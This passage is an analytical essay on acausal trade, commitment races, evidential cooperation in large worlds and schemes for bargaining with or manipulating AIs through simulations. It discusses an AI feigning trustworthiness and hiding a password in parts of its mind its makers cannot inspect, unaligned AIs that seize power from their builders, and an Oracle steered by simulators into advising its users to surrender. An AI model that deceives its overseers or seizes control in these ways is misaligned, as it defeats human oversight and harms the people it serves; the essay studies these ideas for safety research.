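The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction, here 75%, of the most it could gain without making the other worse off. Equal gains, which sounds like the simplest rule, assumes that one calculation is worth as much as one crystal. A and B might each survey other civilizations and adopt the most popular rule if one is clearly ahead; otherwise they have to guess.

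A civilization might avoid guessing by committing to its own terms and leaving the other to accept them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can end badly among agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Whoever commits first therefore has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, for example, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

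Suppose that A, before it has thought about B at all, commits to spending 26 units on crystals if B spends all 100 of its units on calculations, and to spending nothing otherwise. A would gain 274 from this trade and B would gain 4, so if B then studies A and finds the commitment, B does better to accept than to refuse. Kokotajlo explains that who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. A civilization that commits in ignorance can therefore get a better deal than one that studies its partner carefully. B has the same incentive, and could commit to spending 34 units in return for all of A's. If both do this, neither accepts the other's terms and there is no trade.

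Commitments can clash even when neither party is greedy. In the example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each commit to resisting and punishing bullies. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Years later they meet and end up at war. In the table, the two solutions differ by only 6.25 units of A's spending, but if A insists on one and B on the other, A loses a gain of at least 200 and B loses one of at least 275. Civilizations in separate universes can't fight, but they could punish each other by making things the other hates.

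Kokotajlo argues that even advanced civilizations could miss this danger, because the pressure to commit begins before they have done the thinking that would reveal it. All of them would benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. On first hearing about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

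*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) discusses powerful AIs that can make credible commitments. Such an AI could commit to cooperating if and only if the other AI has committed to the same strategy, which would solve a prisoner's dilemma. But two AIs could also commit to demands that can't both be met.

A civilization could reduce the reward for committing early by refusing any terms that the other side fixed before considering the civilization's interests. This works only if others expect the refusal before they set their terms, so the refusal is itself an early commitment, though a less greedy one. A waiting period before commitments become binding would help parties who can see each other's revisions, but A and B have no shared clock and can only calculate what the other's revisions would be. Commitment races therefore look like a more serious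 obstacle to trade than the infinite regress of simulations, which at least has formal answers.

### Looking trustworthy

A partner may also make itself look more reliable than it is. Soares gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, whose makers keep it in a box and would release it in return for half the universe. The AI gains if it convinces them that it would hand over their half, and gains twice as much if it then keeps everything. Suppose they read its code, find most of it reassuring and put the chance that it would keep its promise at 50%. Releasing it would then seem to be worth a quarter of the universe to them. But they would also release a treacherous AI with equally reassuring code, so their decision doesn't depend on whether this AI would keep its promise, and it has no reason to do so.

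Caring about its reputation with better judges wouldn't make the AI honest with its makers. Soares imagines the AI hiding a password in a part of its mind that its makers can't understand. It would cooperate with anyone perceptive enough to find the password and cheat everyone else.

Suppose that, in the full exchange between A and B, B always performs for an honest A and performs for a dishonest A with probability f. A gets 300 calculations if it is honest and 100 + 300f if it cheats, so A gains by cheating only if f is above two thirds. B therefore needs to catch just over a third of A's deceptions to keep A honest, and A needs to catch just over a quarter of B's. A mature civilization that has simulated astronomical numbers of others could probably do that. It would also be studying its partner by calculating from the laws of the partner's universe, and the partner has less control over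 what those calculations reveal than over what it shows an inspector.

A could still deceive B. B can't simulate A's whole universe in full detail, so A could behave well in the parts a simplified model would cover and badly elsewhere. B also needs more than a good average rate of detection, because its choice has to depend on what this particular A will do, and an A that understands B's methods will look for deceptions they miss. Soares's argument implies that trade between civilizations of similar ability is riskier and takes more resources, but it doesn't rule trade out. The argument is much stronger when one side is far less capable, as the users of an inductor probably are compared with a civilization that has existed for billions of years.

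### Who can be a party

A manipulator has to predict its target but doesn't need to be predicted in return. In acausal trade, each party must predict the other, and a trader's partner must also be able to deliver something and be willing to withhold it if the trader cheats. A civilization that could easily manipulate a distant decision might therefore find no suitable trading partner there.

An inductor can't be a party to a trade because it is only a method for turning data into probabilities. It has no goals that a trade could serve, and it can't change a forecast in return for a favor. Its users have goals and control resources in their own universe, so they could offer some of those resources to a civilization that doesn't manipulate their forecasts. They would first have to predict whether that civilization would keep its word, and if they use the inductor to do so, the prediction will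 come partly from programs that the civilization may control.

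## Evidential cooperation in large worlds

A civilization that can't find a suitable trading partner may still have a reason to help strangers in other universes, because its choice is evidence about what similar civilizations do. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a civilization doesn't have to model a particular partner, and its help doesn't depend on what a particular partner does.

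### From a letter game to compromise values

The argument starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a version in which Hofstadter writes to 20 people who can't communicate and who care only about their own bank balances. Each replies with either C, which pays every other player $2, or D, which pays the sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gains $5 by sending D. If all 20 reason this way, they get $5 each instead of the 19 × $2 = $38 each they would get if they all sent C.

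The letter also explains that Hofstadter chose the players because they think alike about such problems. A player whose reasoning leads to C can therefore expect the same reasoning to lead the others to C. Hofstadter called this superrationality. He compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. The argument becomes important only if three further premises hold. The world must be large enough to contain a great many agents who can't affect one another, as it would be if space is infinite or if any of several multiverse theories is correct. Some of these agents must care about what happens in places they will never reach. And their decisions about whether to cooperate must be correlated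 even though they want different things.

Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. They can do 1 unit of good by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who value art and discovery. Somewhere else, an art lover lives among plenty of art and much suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each does better by helping the other's cause.

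Oesterheld concludes that such agents should all pursue the same compromise values in their own universes. These are a weighted sum of everyone's goals,

$$u^*=\sum_i\lambda_i u_i$$

where uᵢ is agent i's utility function and λᵢ its weight. To act on this, the agents need at least a rough idea of what the others want and some ability to provide it.

### When cooperating pays

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c, and that agent i would provide it with a benefit bᵢ by cooperating. Let Δᵢ be how much more likely agent i is to cooperate given that the first agent does:

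$$\Delta_i=P(i\text{ cooperates}\mid\text{I cooperate})-P(i\text{ cooperates}\mid\text{I do not})$$

Cooperation is worthwhile if

$$\sum_i\Delta_i b_i>c$$

Oesterheld shows that, with two agents, cooperating is worthwhile when Δ times the benefit exceeds the cost, where Δ is how much more likely the other agent is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you don't. If the two agents make the same choice 80% of the time, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit has to be more than 5/3 of the cost. With more agents, the benefits add up. In Hofstadter's game, cooperating costs $5 and the 19 other players can each provide $2, so Δ only has to exceed 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

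In a very large population, even a tiny Δ can matter. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us. If a billion others remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. As long as the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another, we can be nearly certain of gaining some cooperators, so this isn't a bet on a remote chance of a huge reward. Similarly, someone who draws a great many balls from a box, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, can be nearly certain of drawing some blue ones.

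Cooperation has a hidden downside. Some of the correlated agents share our values, and if they cooperate too, they spend less on the things we both want. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) includes this downside in its model.

The model has a million agents, and the agent making the decision is one of 10,000 that share the same values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among the values of all million agents. The deciding agent's choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if that agent shares its values and by 0.001 if not. The table shows the expected money that each choice yields for the deciding agent's values.

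| Source of the money | Agent takes $1 | Agent shares $3 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Others with the same values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **$21.00** | **$30.33** |

Sharing is the better choice here, but the result depends on the ratio between the two influences. If the influence on agents with different values were 0.0002 instead of 0.001, sharing would bring in only about $6.60. Sharing breaks even when that influence is about 0.0007, roughly a third of the influence on agents with the same values. In a large population, scaling both influences by the same factor makes little difference.

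With the original influences, a value system held by fewer than about 1,000 of the million agents would gain more if those agents took the $1. Agents in such a small group are in a different position from everyone else, so their choices may no longer be correlated with the others' choices. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that the model ignores this.

### No partner in particular

In the trade between A and B, A made crystals because B would otherwise have withheld the calculations. In ECL, the agent that receives help doesn't need to be able to return it. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players, each of whom can give the next one $5 or keep $2. Players don't know their own positions and can't do anything for the player behind them. But a player who chooses to give thereby gets evidence that the player behind them, who is in the same situation, gives too.

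This extends ECL to parties with very unequal power or knowledge. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who believes that computation can't produce consciousness and therefore doesn't care what happens in computable universes. Their inhabitants may care about Luca's world but can do nothing that Luca values. Oesterheld argues that Luca should help them anyway if Luca can do so with little sacrifice, because this makes it more likely that agents whom Luca can't help will help Luca. In another of Oesterheld's examples, the inhabitants of a universe as simple as the Game of Life see little reason to believe in other universes and cooperate only among themselves. Civilizations in more complicated universes should still include them in their cooperation. A civilization inside a short program and the users of an uncomputable inductor might therefore cooperate through ECL even if they couldn't trade.

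Correlation can also be asymmetric. Lukas Finnveden wrote a series of posts on ECL in 2023, including *Asymmetric ECL* and *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence*. Nguyen and Aldred's 2024 post, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, credits him with an argument related to a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but none of this holds in reverse. The question is whom Alice should help.

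Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred agree that Alice should help Charlie. If everyone helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, and her decision is evidence that Bob follows the same rule and helps her. Helping Bob seems natural because Alice's choice is evidence about his, but if everyone followed that rule, Bob would help Charlie and Alice would gain nothing from Bob's cooperation.

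ECL also avoids some of the problems of trade. A civilization that only pretends to help has evidence that others are pretending too, so it gains nothing by looking more generous than it is. It can't exempt itself from cooperating either. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to exempt herself. Oesterheld thinks the only safe exclusion is of agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, since no cooperator risks being excluded by it.

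One commenter on the second 2024 post doubted that ECL and acausal trade are really different. If two agents are alike except that one has started reasoning about ECL, that difference might break the correlation between them. The agent must therefore ask whether its current reasoning matches the other's, which is close to the mutual prediction that trade requires. Another participant accepted that the reasoning is partly circular but replied that the two differ in practice, because traders want to verify what their partners do, whereas in ECL it can be better not to know.

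### A formal model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem among n players who are unsure about one another. Each player has a type t, which covers both its values and its circumstances. A player of type t believes that any other player has type t′ with probability p(t′ | t). If type t′ follows policy α, each player of that type contributes u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}) to the goals of type t. The expected utility for type t is

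$$EU_t(\alpha)=u_{t,t}(\alpha_t)+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'})$$

The first term is what the player does for itself, and it becomes negligible when n is large. A compromise β then leaves type t at least as well off as α if

$$\sum_{t'\neq t}p(t'\mid t)\big[u_{t',t}(\beta_{t'})-u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'})\big]\ \ge\ p(t\mid t)\big[u_{t,t}(\alpha_t)-u_{t,t}(\beta_t)\big]$$

The left side is the gain from other types' help, and the right side is the loss when players of one's own type spend less on their own goals. If a player is certain that everyone shares its type, the left side is zero. The model assumes that contributions from different universes add up, which suits someone who cares about total well-being across all universes but not someone who cares about the average.

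Treutlein then considers two types with equal resources and diminishing returns. As an illustration, suppose that spending x on a goal produces √x units of it. Let p be each player's belief that a random other player is of the opposite type. The best symmetric compromise raises each side's expected utility by a fraction

$$\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2}-1$$

| Belief that another player has the other values | Share of resources each gives to the other values | Gain over not cooperating |
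|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When p is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Each side expects fewer players to help it, and each of those players also gives less. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", after earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. The gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic. ECL could therefore be valid and still justify only a very small change in what a civilization does.

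Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to show that cooperation can be stable. A dependency equilibrium is a joint set of beliefs about what everyone does, under which each player's action has the best expected result given that the player takes it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, but so can any outcome that makes some players better off than in an ordinary equilibrium and none worse off. The concept therefore doesn't determine which of many compromises the players should expect.

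### Choosing the weights

Oesterheld argues against adopting compromise values that still favor one's own goals. For example, two agents in symmetrical situations can each take x for themselves or give the other slightly more than x. If each gives its own goals even a little extra weight, in some cases both will keep x, although both would have done better by giving. Treutlein proves that cooperators can reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without harming someone else only if they all maximize the same weighted sum.

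The weights still have to be chosen, because multiplying a utility function by 100 changes a sum that includes it without changing what its owner would choose. One common remedy is to rescale every function to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire and a beggar would then count equally, so the millionaire would give up half a fortune for very little in return and would have no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, perhaps in proportion to the resources they contribute, but has no exact formula.

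Treutlein would start from a bargaining solution and let it determine the weights, because rescaling can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. The Nash solution is a plausible choice that agents might reach independently, but it requires a fallback point, which is what each side gets without a compromise. Agents in ECL never actually bargain, so it isn't obvious what the fallback is. The natural candidate is the outcome in which everyone pursues their own goals. If agents instead choose fallbacks that strengthen their bargaining positions, some can end up worse off than with no cooperation.

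Subgroups might also leave and compromise only among themselves. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution doesn't always prevent this. If the remaining players would each respond by pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two players can harm a third.

Civilizations that agree perfectly on values may still not know what each of them should do. In another game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 identical players can each send a telegram, and the senders win a billion dollars each if exactly five do so. The players all want five telegrams sent but don't know who should send them, so their best shared policy is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which succeeds only about 20% of the time. ECL works much better when each universe's contribution is valuable regardless of what happens in the others.

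### Whether the right agents are correlated

Critics of ECL mostly accept that one should cooperate with a near-copy, but they doubt that many agents are similar enough to be correlated with us and yet want different things. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler argues that two agents must have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. A person's mood, or who happens to tell them a fact, can change what they conclude, so even one person on two different days might not meet these conditions. Agents that do meet them probably have similar origins and therefore similar values. The rest could have values that nobody can predict, which makes them hard to help. Buhler wrote this in 2023 and no longer necessarily agrees with all of it.

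DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. DiGiovanni applies this mainly to humans and early AIs, but thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

A larger population makes up for weak correlation overall, but it multiplies the agents who share our values along with everyone else, so it doesn't answer this objection. In Nguyen and Aldred's model, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the influence on agents with other values drops below about a third of the influence on those with the same values. With the square-root returns in the table above, cooperation would shrink but never stop. Suppose half of all agents share a civilization's values and its choice is nine times as informative about them as about the rest. It should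 then act as if only 10% of agents had other values, and give away about 1.2% of its resources for a gain of 0.6%.

Oesterheld replies that decision theories are about how to pursue goals, whatever those goals are, so sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as people playing for money. Nguyen and Aldred add that successful reasoners probably converge on similar methods. They also think that agents with very different options can face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting everyone who does ECL. One commenter called this claim a huge crux and remained unconvinced, and Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that differences in options make ECL irrelevant. Nguyen thinks the correlation with other value systems is strong enough, but the two posts contain no joint position on the ratio.

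These replies show that decisions can be correlated between agents with different values, but they don't show that this correlation is nearly as strong as it is between agents who share values. The replies are more persuasive for very advanced civilizations, whose reasoning may depend less on mood and accident than a person's does. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of this research, says that ECL isn't one of its current priorities.

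### Knowing too much

Correlation is useful only while an agent is uncertain about what others will do. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game who takes a postcard to the post office, intending to cooperate. A clerk there, whose predictions are almost always right, tells the player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. An evidential reasoner then switches to defecting, like the second mover in a prisoner's dilemma. The clerk tells every player something similar, and nearly all of them defect. They would have defected even if the clerk had predicted that everyone else would cooperate.

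Information about circumstances can be just as damaging. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share a machine that makes only one flavor of cake. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Each can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. Before they know the flavor, they agree that all the cake should go to whoever likes it more. If the flavors are equally likely and a cake of the less favored flavor is worth 1, this plan gives each agent an expected value of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each sends cake only to itself. If the machine makes vanilla, the first agent gets nothing by keeping to the plan and would get 1 by abandoning it.

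In both cases, as in trade, the remedy is to be updateless or to commit in advance. Nguyen and Aldred similarly suggest committing to ECL early, in case one's correlation with others weakens over time. But an agent that commits early must choose a policy, and perhaps the compromise weights, before it knows much about the other parties. Oesterheld expects the weights to change little once a few basic facts are known, because nobody is likely to learn much about the multiverse as a whole.

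That is reasonable for people on Earth but less so for the civilization in Christiano's story, which could learn what others do more reliably from its survey than from its own choice. It would then have little evidential reason to cooperate, either by helping distant strangers or by not manipulating them, unless it was updateless or had committed itself before the survey.

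## Simulation-based bargaining, and where an offer becomes manipulation

A civilization that already knows what others do can still bargain through simulations, because a simulated reward can influence even a causal reasoner. David Matolcsi describes a detailed scheme of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). The scheme is aimed at AIs that have seized power from the people who built them, but a civilization could make a similar offer to anyone whose circumstances it can simulate.

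### Ten planets for one

Suppose humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals, and then spreads through a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that the AI spend a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next. They give it ten planets in their universe if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, leaves people otherwise unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it doesn't do all of this, it gets at most a server to run on.

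The AI has to rewrite its code before it can work out whether it is in a simulation. If it really has taken over Earth, it will later colonize more space than anyone would plausibly simulate and become confident that its world is real, but by then its new code will already protect the humans. Any attempt to test for a simulation therefore counts as a refusal.

Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for each person it killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it left some population alive and free. An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish a limited task, might agree to much more, because an extra planet is worth little to it. The simulators would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared the humans, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily.

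### Earlier versions

Rolf Nelson suggested something similar in 2007, on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). One post describes a puzzle about an AI that, like an inductor, weights each explanation of its observations by program length. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI, but Bob would build a dangerous one by mistake, and a coin flip decides who gets the job. Alice announces in advance that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of Bob's AI, show the copy exactly what Bob's AI would have seen if Bob had won, and reward the copy only if it treats people well.

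The dangerous AI gets a payoff of 1 if it takes over without regard for people and 0.999 if it makes room for them. If it is Alice's copy, ignoring people gets it nothing, so it should make room for them if it assigns a probability above 0.001 to being the copy. The two explanations are almost the same program, except that one might have to pick out the second powerful AI ever built and the other the first. Since log₂ 0.001 is about −10, the AI cooperates as long as the explanation involving Alice is at most about ten bits longer.

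Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to believe that its world was real. The AI might also create many simulated copies of itself. Nelson noted that a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga was a precursor. In it, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender.

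The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "anthropic capture" for an AI that serves its possible simulators because it thinks it may be in their simulation. *Message to Any Future AI* later used Nelson's idea to argue to AIs themselves that someone is probably testing how they treat humans.

### When accepting pays

Consider an AI that values every planet equally, and let q be the probability that it is in one of the simulations. If it takes Earth, it gains a planet only if its world is real, because a simulated planet is worthless to it. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets only if it is in a simulation. Sparing them is the better choice if

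$$10q>1-q,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\tfrac1{11}$$

Now let r be the probability that simulators who see the AI spare the humans really do pay. The condition becomes

$$q>\frac{1}{1+10r}$$

| Chance of payment | Probability of being in a simulation above which sparing pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 90.9% |

People might change their minds and break the promise. One commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that nobody today can bind their future self, any more than a child can commit a future fortune to comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks an adult probably would honor such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Another commenter replied that an AI with no idea whether people would keep the promise would put the chance at one half and accept anyway. At that chance, and with a reward of ten planets, accepting is correct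 if q is above one sixth.

The simulators might also want something else. Soares asks why they would reward an AI for sparing humans rather than for achieving its own goals or filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that people who once feared being killed by an AI, and their descendants, have an obvious reason to simulate that moment and reward mercy. This is a good reason to think such simulators are more likely than ones who like corkscrews, but it doesn't establish how large r is.

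One planet may also be too small a reward, because an AI that wants to expand quickly might use the whole Earth as a factory, and sparing the humans would delay it. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one in five billion of the galaxies we could reach becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for alien rivals, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of all reachable resources. That is far more than ten planets, so the simulators would have to raise the reward, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to offer a ten-millionth of everything they controlled. A reward of this size would not stop an AI from killing people during the takeover if that improved its chance of winning the whole universe.

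### Why this is a trade

Matolcsi regards the scheme as an acausal trade between worlds where humanity keeps control of AI and worlds where it loses control. To see why, suppose that humanity succeeds in a fraction s of worlds. In each of these it runs N simulations and pays m planets to every AI that spares the humans. An AI choosing a policy for all its possible situations gives up one planet in each failed world and gains Nm planets in each successful one. The policy of sparing the humans is worthwhile if

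$$sNm>1-s$$

Only the product of N and m matters. A million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth exactly as much to this AI as one with a reward of ten million. Each successful civilization has to give more than four planets in total if s is 20%, and about a million if s is one in a million.

Soares concludes that the AI's incentive comes entirely from the resources offered, and that the simulations add nothing. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that cares about outcomes in every world, but doubts that the first AI to take over would reason that way. A causal reasoner might care a lot about the probability that it is in a simulation. Dividing the same offer among many simulations raises that probability and takes few extra resources.

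The successful civilization gives up more planets than it saves, so someone who values all planets equally would refuse to make this trade. Matolcsi would make it because of caring more about preventing the deaths of everyone on Earth than about a few extra planets in a universe that already has plenty. As with the calculations and crystals, both sides gain because they value the goods differently.

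An AI in the real world that spares the humans receives nothing for it. The ten planets go to AIs in simulations elsewhere, much as insurance premiums from people whose houses never burn down pay for the houses that do. The deal is good only when judged before the AI knows which world it is in.

### Whether anyone could afford to pay

Soares doubts that the successful worlds have enough to offer. Many physicists think that quantum events split the world into branches, and Soares points out that the outcome may already be fixed in nearly all of them. A 20% chance of success may then reflect people's ignorance of the outcome rather than success in 20% of branches. If a doomed branch is 75 coin-flip coincidences away from success, the successful branches that share its past have only about 2⁻⁷⁵ of its weight. They would have to give up about 4 × 10²² stars for every star they saved, which is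 roughly everything they own.

Matolcsi replies that the rescuers needn't share our recent past. A human civilization that split from ours 200 years ago could make the same offer if its members had also been unsure whether they would succeed. Soares answers that such distant relatives have a great many other failed civilizations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. But he agrees that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, because different people would have been born. The objection is therefore strong against rescue by people nearly identical to the victims but much weaker against rescue by more distant relatives.

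Soares also argued that the civilizations offering rewards couldn't know what to offer. One AI may want paperclips and another gold obelisks, so a civilization that doesn't know which AI destroyed its relatives must divide its reward among many goals. But if the simulators imitate how such AIs come about, each goal appears about as often in the simulations as in the real failed worlds. An AI whose goal is one of a thousand equally common ones gets a thousandth of the rewards but also makes only a thousandth of the sacrifices, so the trade is no worse for it.

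Soares argued that the simulators would spend nearly all their effort on AIs that never existed in any real branch, but withdrew the argument after Matolcsi proposed a bet and the two discussed it privately. Simulators could, for example, avoid the problem by secretly watching real alien civilizations until one of them was about to build a dangerous AI.

Soares still thinks the scheme has a simpler version, in which a civilization that met such an AI could, without simulating anything, openly buy copies of the AI's makers for more than it took to store them. The buyers might have strange reasons for wanting the copies, so Soares expects this to lead to something weird more often than to a pleasant life. Matolcsi would run some simulations anyway, so that an AI that finds no aliens within reach still has a reason to be careful.

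Another objection is that the successful civilization might prefer to use the planets itself. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, in which case buying back a doomed Earth would be a waste. Matolcsi responds that people who disagree with Soares can use their own share of the resources for the trade. This is a good answer if individuals still control resources in that future.

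AIs could also make counteroffers. An AI that had taken over its universe could simulate young AIs and reward them for ignoring the humans, and if AIs win much more often than humans do, they have far more resources to offer. But the simulations take few resources compared with the rewards, and an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up more than one planet to gain one. Some humans would give up far more than that to save Earth, so Matolcsi thinks the AIs would struggle to make a better offer.

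### The Oracle that nobody pays

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, published later in 2024, describes simulators who also exploit an agent's uncertainty about where it is, but offer it nothing. In its example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that always makes its best honest prediction. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and humanity would probably win a war over it. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and if they give in.

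The Oracle reasons that other civilizations would like to influence important decisions like this one. A short simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one, and this Oracle is probably simulated. It infers that the simulators' values probably resemble the aliens' more than humanity's. It expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if it recommends giving in, and a disappointed one if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better, and the real humans hand over their territory.

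As an illustration, suppose that the President would really approve with probability 90% after a war and 20% after giving in. Let q again be the probability that the Oracle is in a simulation, and suppose that the simulators always show approval after a surrender and disapproval after a war. The Oracle's forecasts are

$$P(\text{approval}\mid\text{war})=0.9(1-q),\qquad P(\text{approval}\mid\text{surrender})=0.2(1-q)+q$$

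The forecast favors surrender once q exceeds 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. In the bargain over Earth, the simulators could make a small q sufficient by offering more planets. Here they don't have to give anything up, because they only have to decide what a simulated Oracle sees.

The people who live with the consequences may have good reason to disagree with the Oracle about q. In the story, a farmer whose family the aliens have enslaved asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The detail of that life is good evidence for the farmer, but the Oracle has heard only one sentence from the farmer and thinks the rest of the life doesn't exist. Even if they agreed about q, the humans would still have been wrong to ask for a bare probability instead of weighing each outcome by how much depended on it.

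Matolcsi thinks the argument about the universal prior differs only in where the weight comes from. The simulators may need only one simulation if a very short program can specify its location. An inductor would give that simulation as much weight as the Oracle gives to millions of ordinary ones.

### Offer, threat or trick

In a discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy said that the attack has a "structure similar to acausal bargaining" between the AI and the attacker. In both cases, the simulators predict what the agent will conclude about them and the agent infers what they want, but in the Oracle story only one side gains.

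Simulators can manipulate an AI without making it an offer even if, unlike an Oracle, it has goals. In a story Kosoy tells, wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world, using a spell that makes it want to help whoever summoned it. The being studies which simple universes would simulate someone in its position, decides that the simulators are its true summoners, and sets out to serve them. In an alternative ending, it merely predicts that they will change the simulation. In neither version do the simulators offer the being anything that serves its goals.

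Simulators can manipulate an agent even if they keep their promises. In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant described manipulation through the prior as offering the agent a bad acausal trade. The agent's prior gives the simulators too much weight, so the agent does something irreversible in return for a reward that it will probably never get. Suppose simulators offer an AI ten planets if it is in a simulation, in exchange for one planet if it isn't, and the right odds of its being in a simulation are 1 to 100. If its prior makes the odds even, it expects to gain 4.5 planets by accepting. At the right odds, it loses about 0.9 planets on average by accepting, even though the simulators give every simulated AI its ten planets. Another participant objected to calling this a trade, because believing that one may be in a simulation isn't the same as making a deal.

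Matolcsi makes a similar distinction and would like humanity to make fair deals with simulators without being "stupidly tricked like the Oracle". The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Do the simulators keep a promise? | Does the reward serve the recipient's goals? | Would the recipient agree if it knew the right weights? | Who loses if the real agent complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten planets for sparing the humans | Yes, if they honor it | Yes | Yes, if q is above 1/11 | The real AI, which gives up Earth as a fair price for the chance of a reward |
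| The same offer to an AI with a distorted prior | Yes | Yes | No | The real AI, which gives up Earth for too small a chance |
| The Oracle | They make none | It has no goals | Its users would refuse | Its users |
| The summoned being | They make none | There is no reward | Only if it really is in a simulation | The wizards |

By this standard, parts of Matolcsi's plan are hard to defend as a fair offer. If humanity's chance of success is very low, an AI might calculate this correctly and decide that the simulators can't offer it enough. Matolcsi suggests interfering with the thinking of simulated AIs so that they wrongly reach the same conclusion. A real AI could then no longer trust its own correct calculation, and might accept terms it would reject if it knew the truth. Matolcsi is unsure whether this would be ethical and thinks the plan could work without it. The rule against testing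 for a simulation is easier to justify, because an insurer also has to sell its policies before anyone knows which houses will burn.

Nelson's version allowed for punishment as well as reward, which raises the question of when an offer becomes a threat. Matolcsi wants AIs to be glad they were simulated, even if they refuse the offer. Whether an AI would be glad can depend on how it counts its copies. Suppose a real AI is certain to survive, and a million simulated copies of it each have a 25% chance of surviving if they refuse. If the AI cares about the total number of survivors, it can expect 250,000 more. If it cares about the average copy's chance of survival, that chance falls from 100% to about 25%, so the offer is a threat to that AI. Soares argues that a sound reasoner would ignore the threat, since agents that give in to threats attract more of them. Threats can also stay believable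 longer than promises, because an agent that complies will notice if its reward never arrives but won't find out whether anyone would have carried out the punishment.

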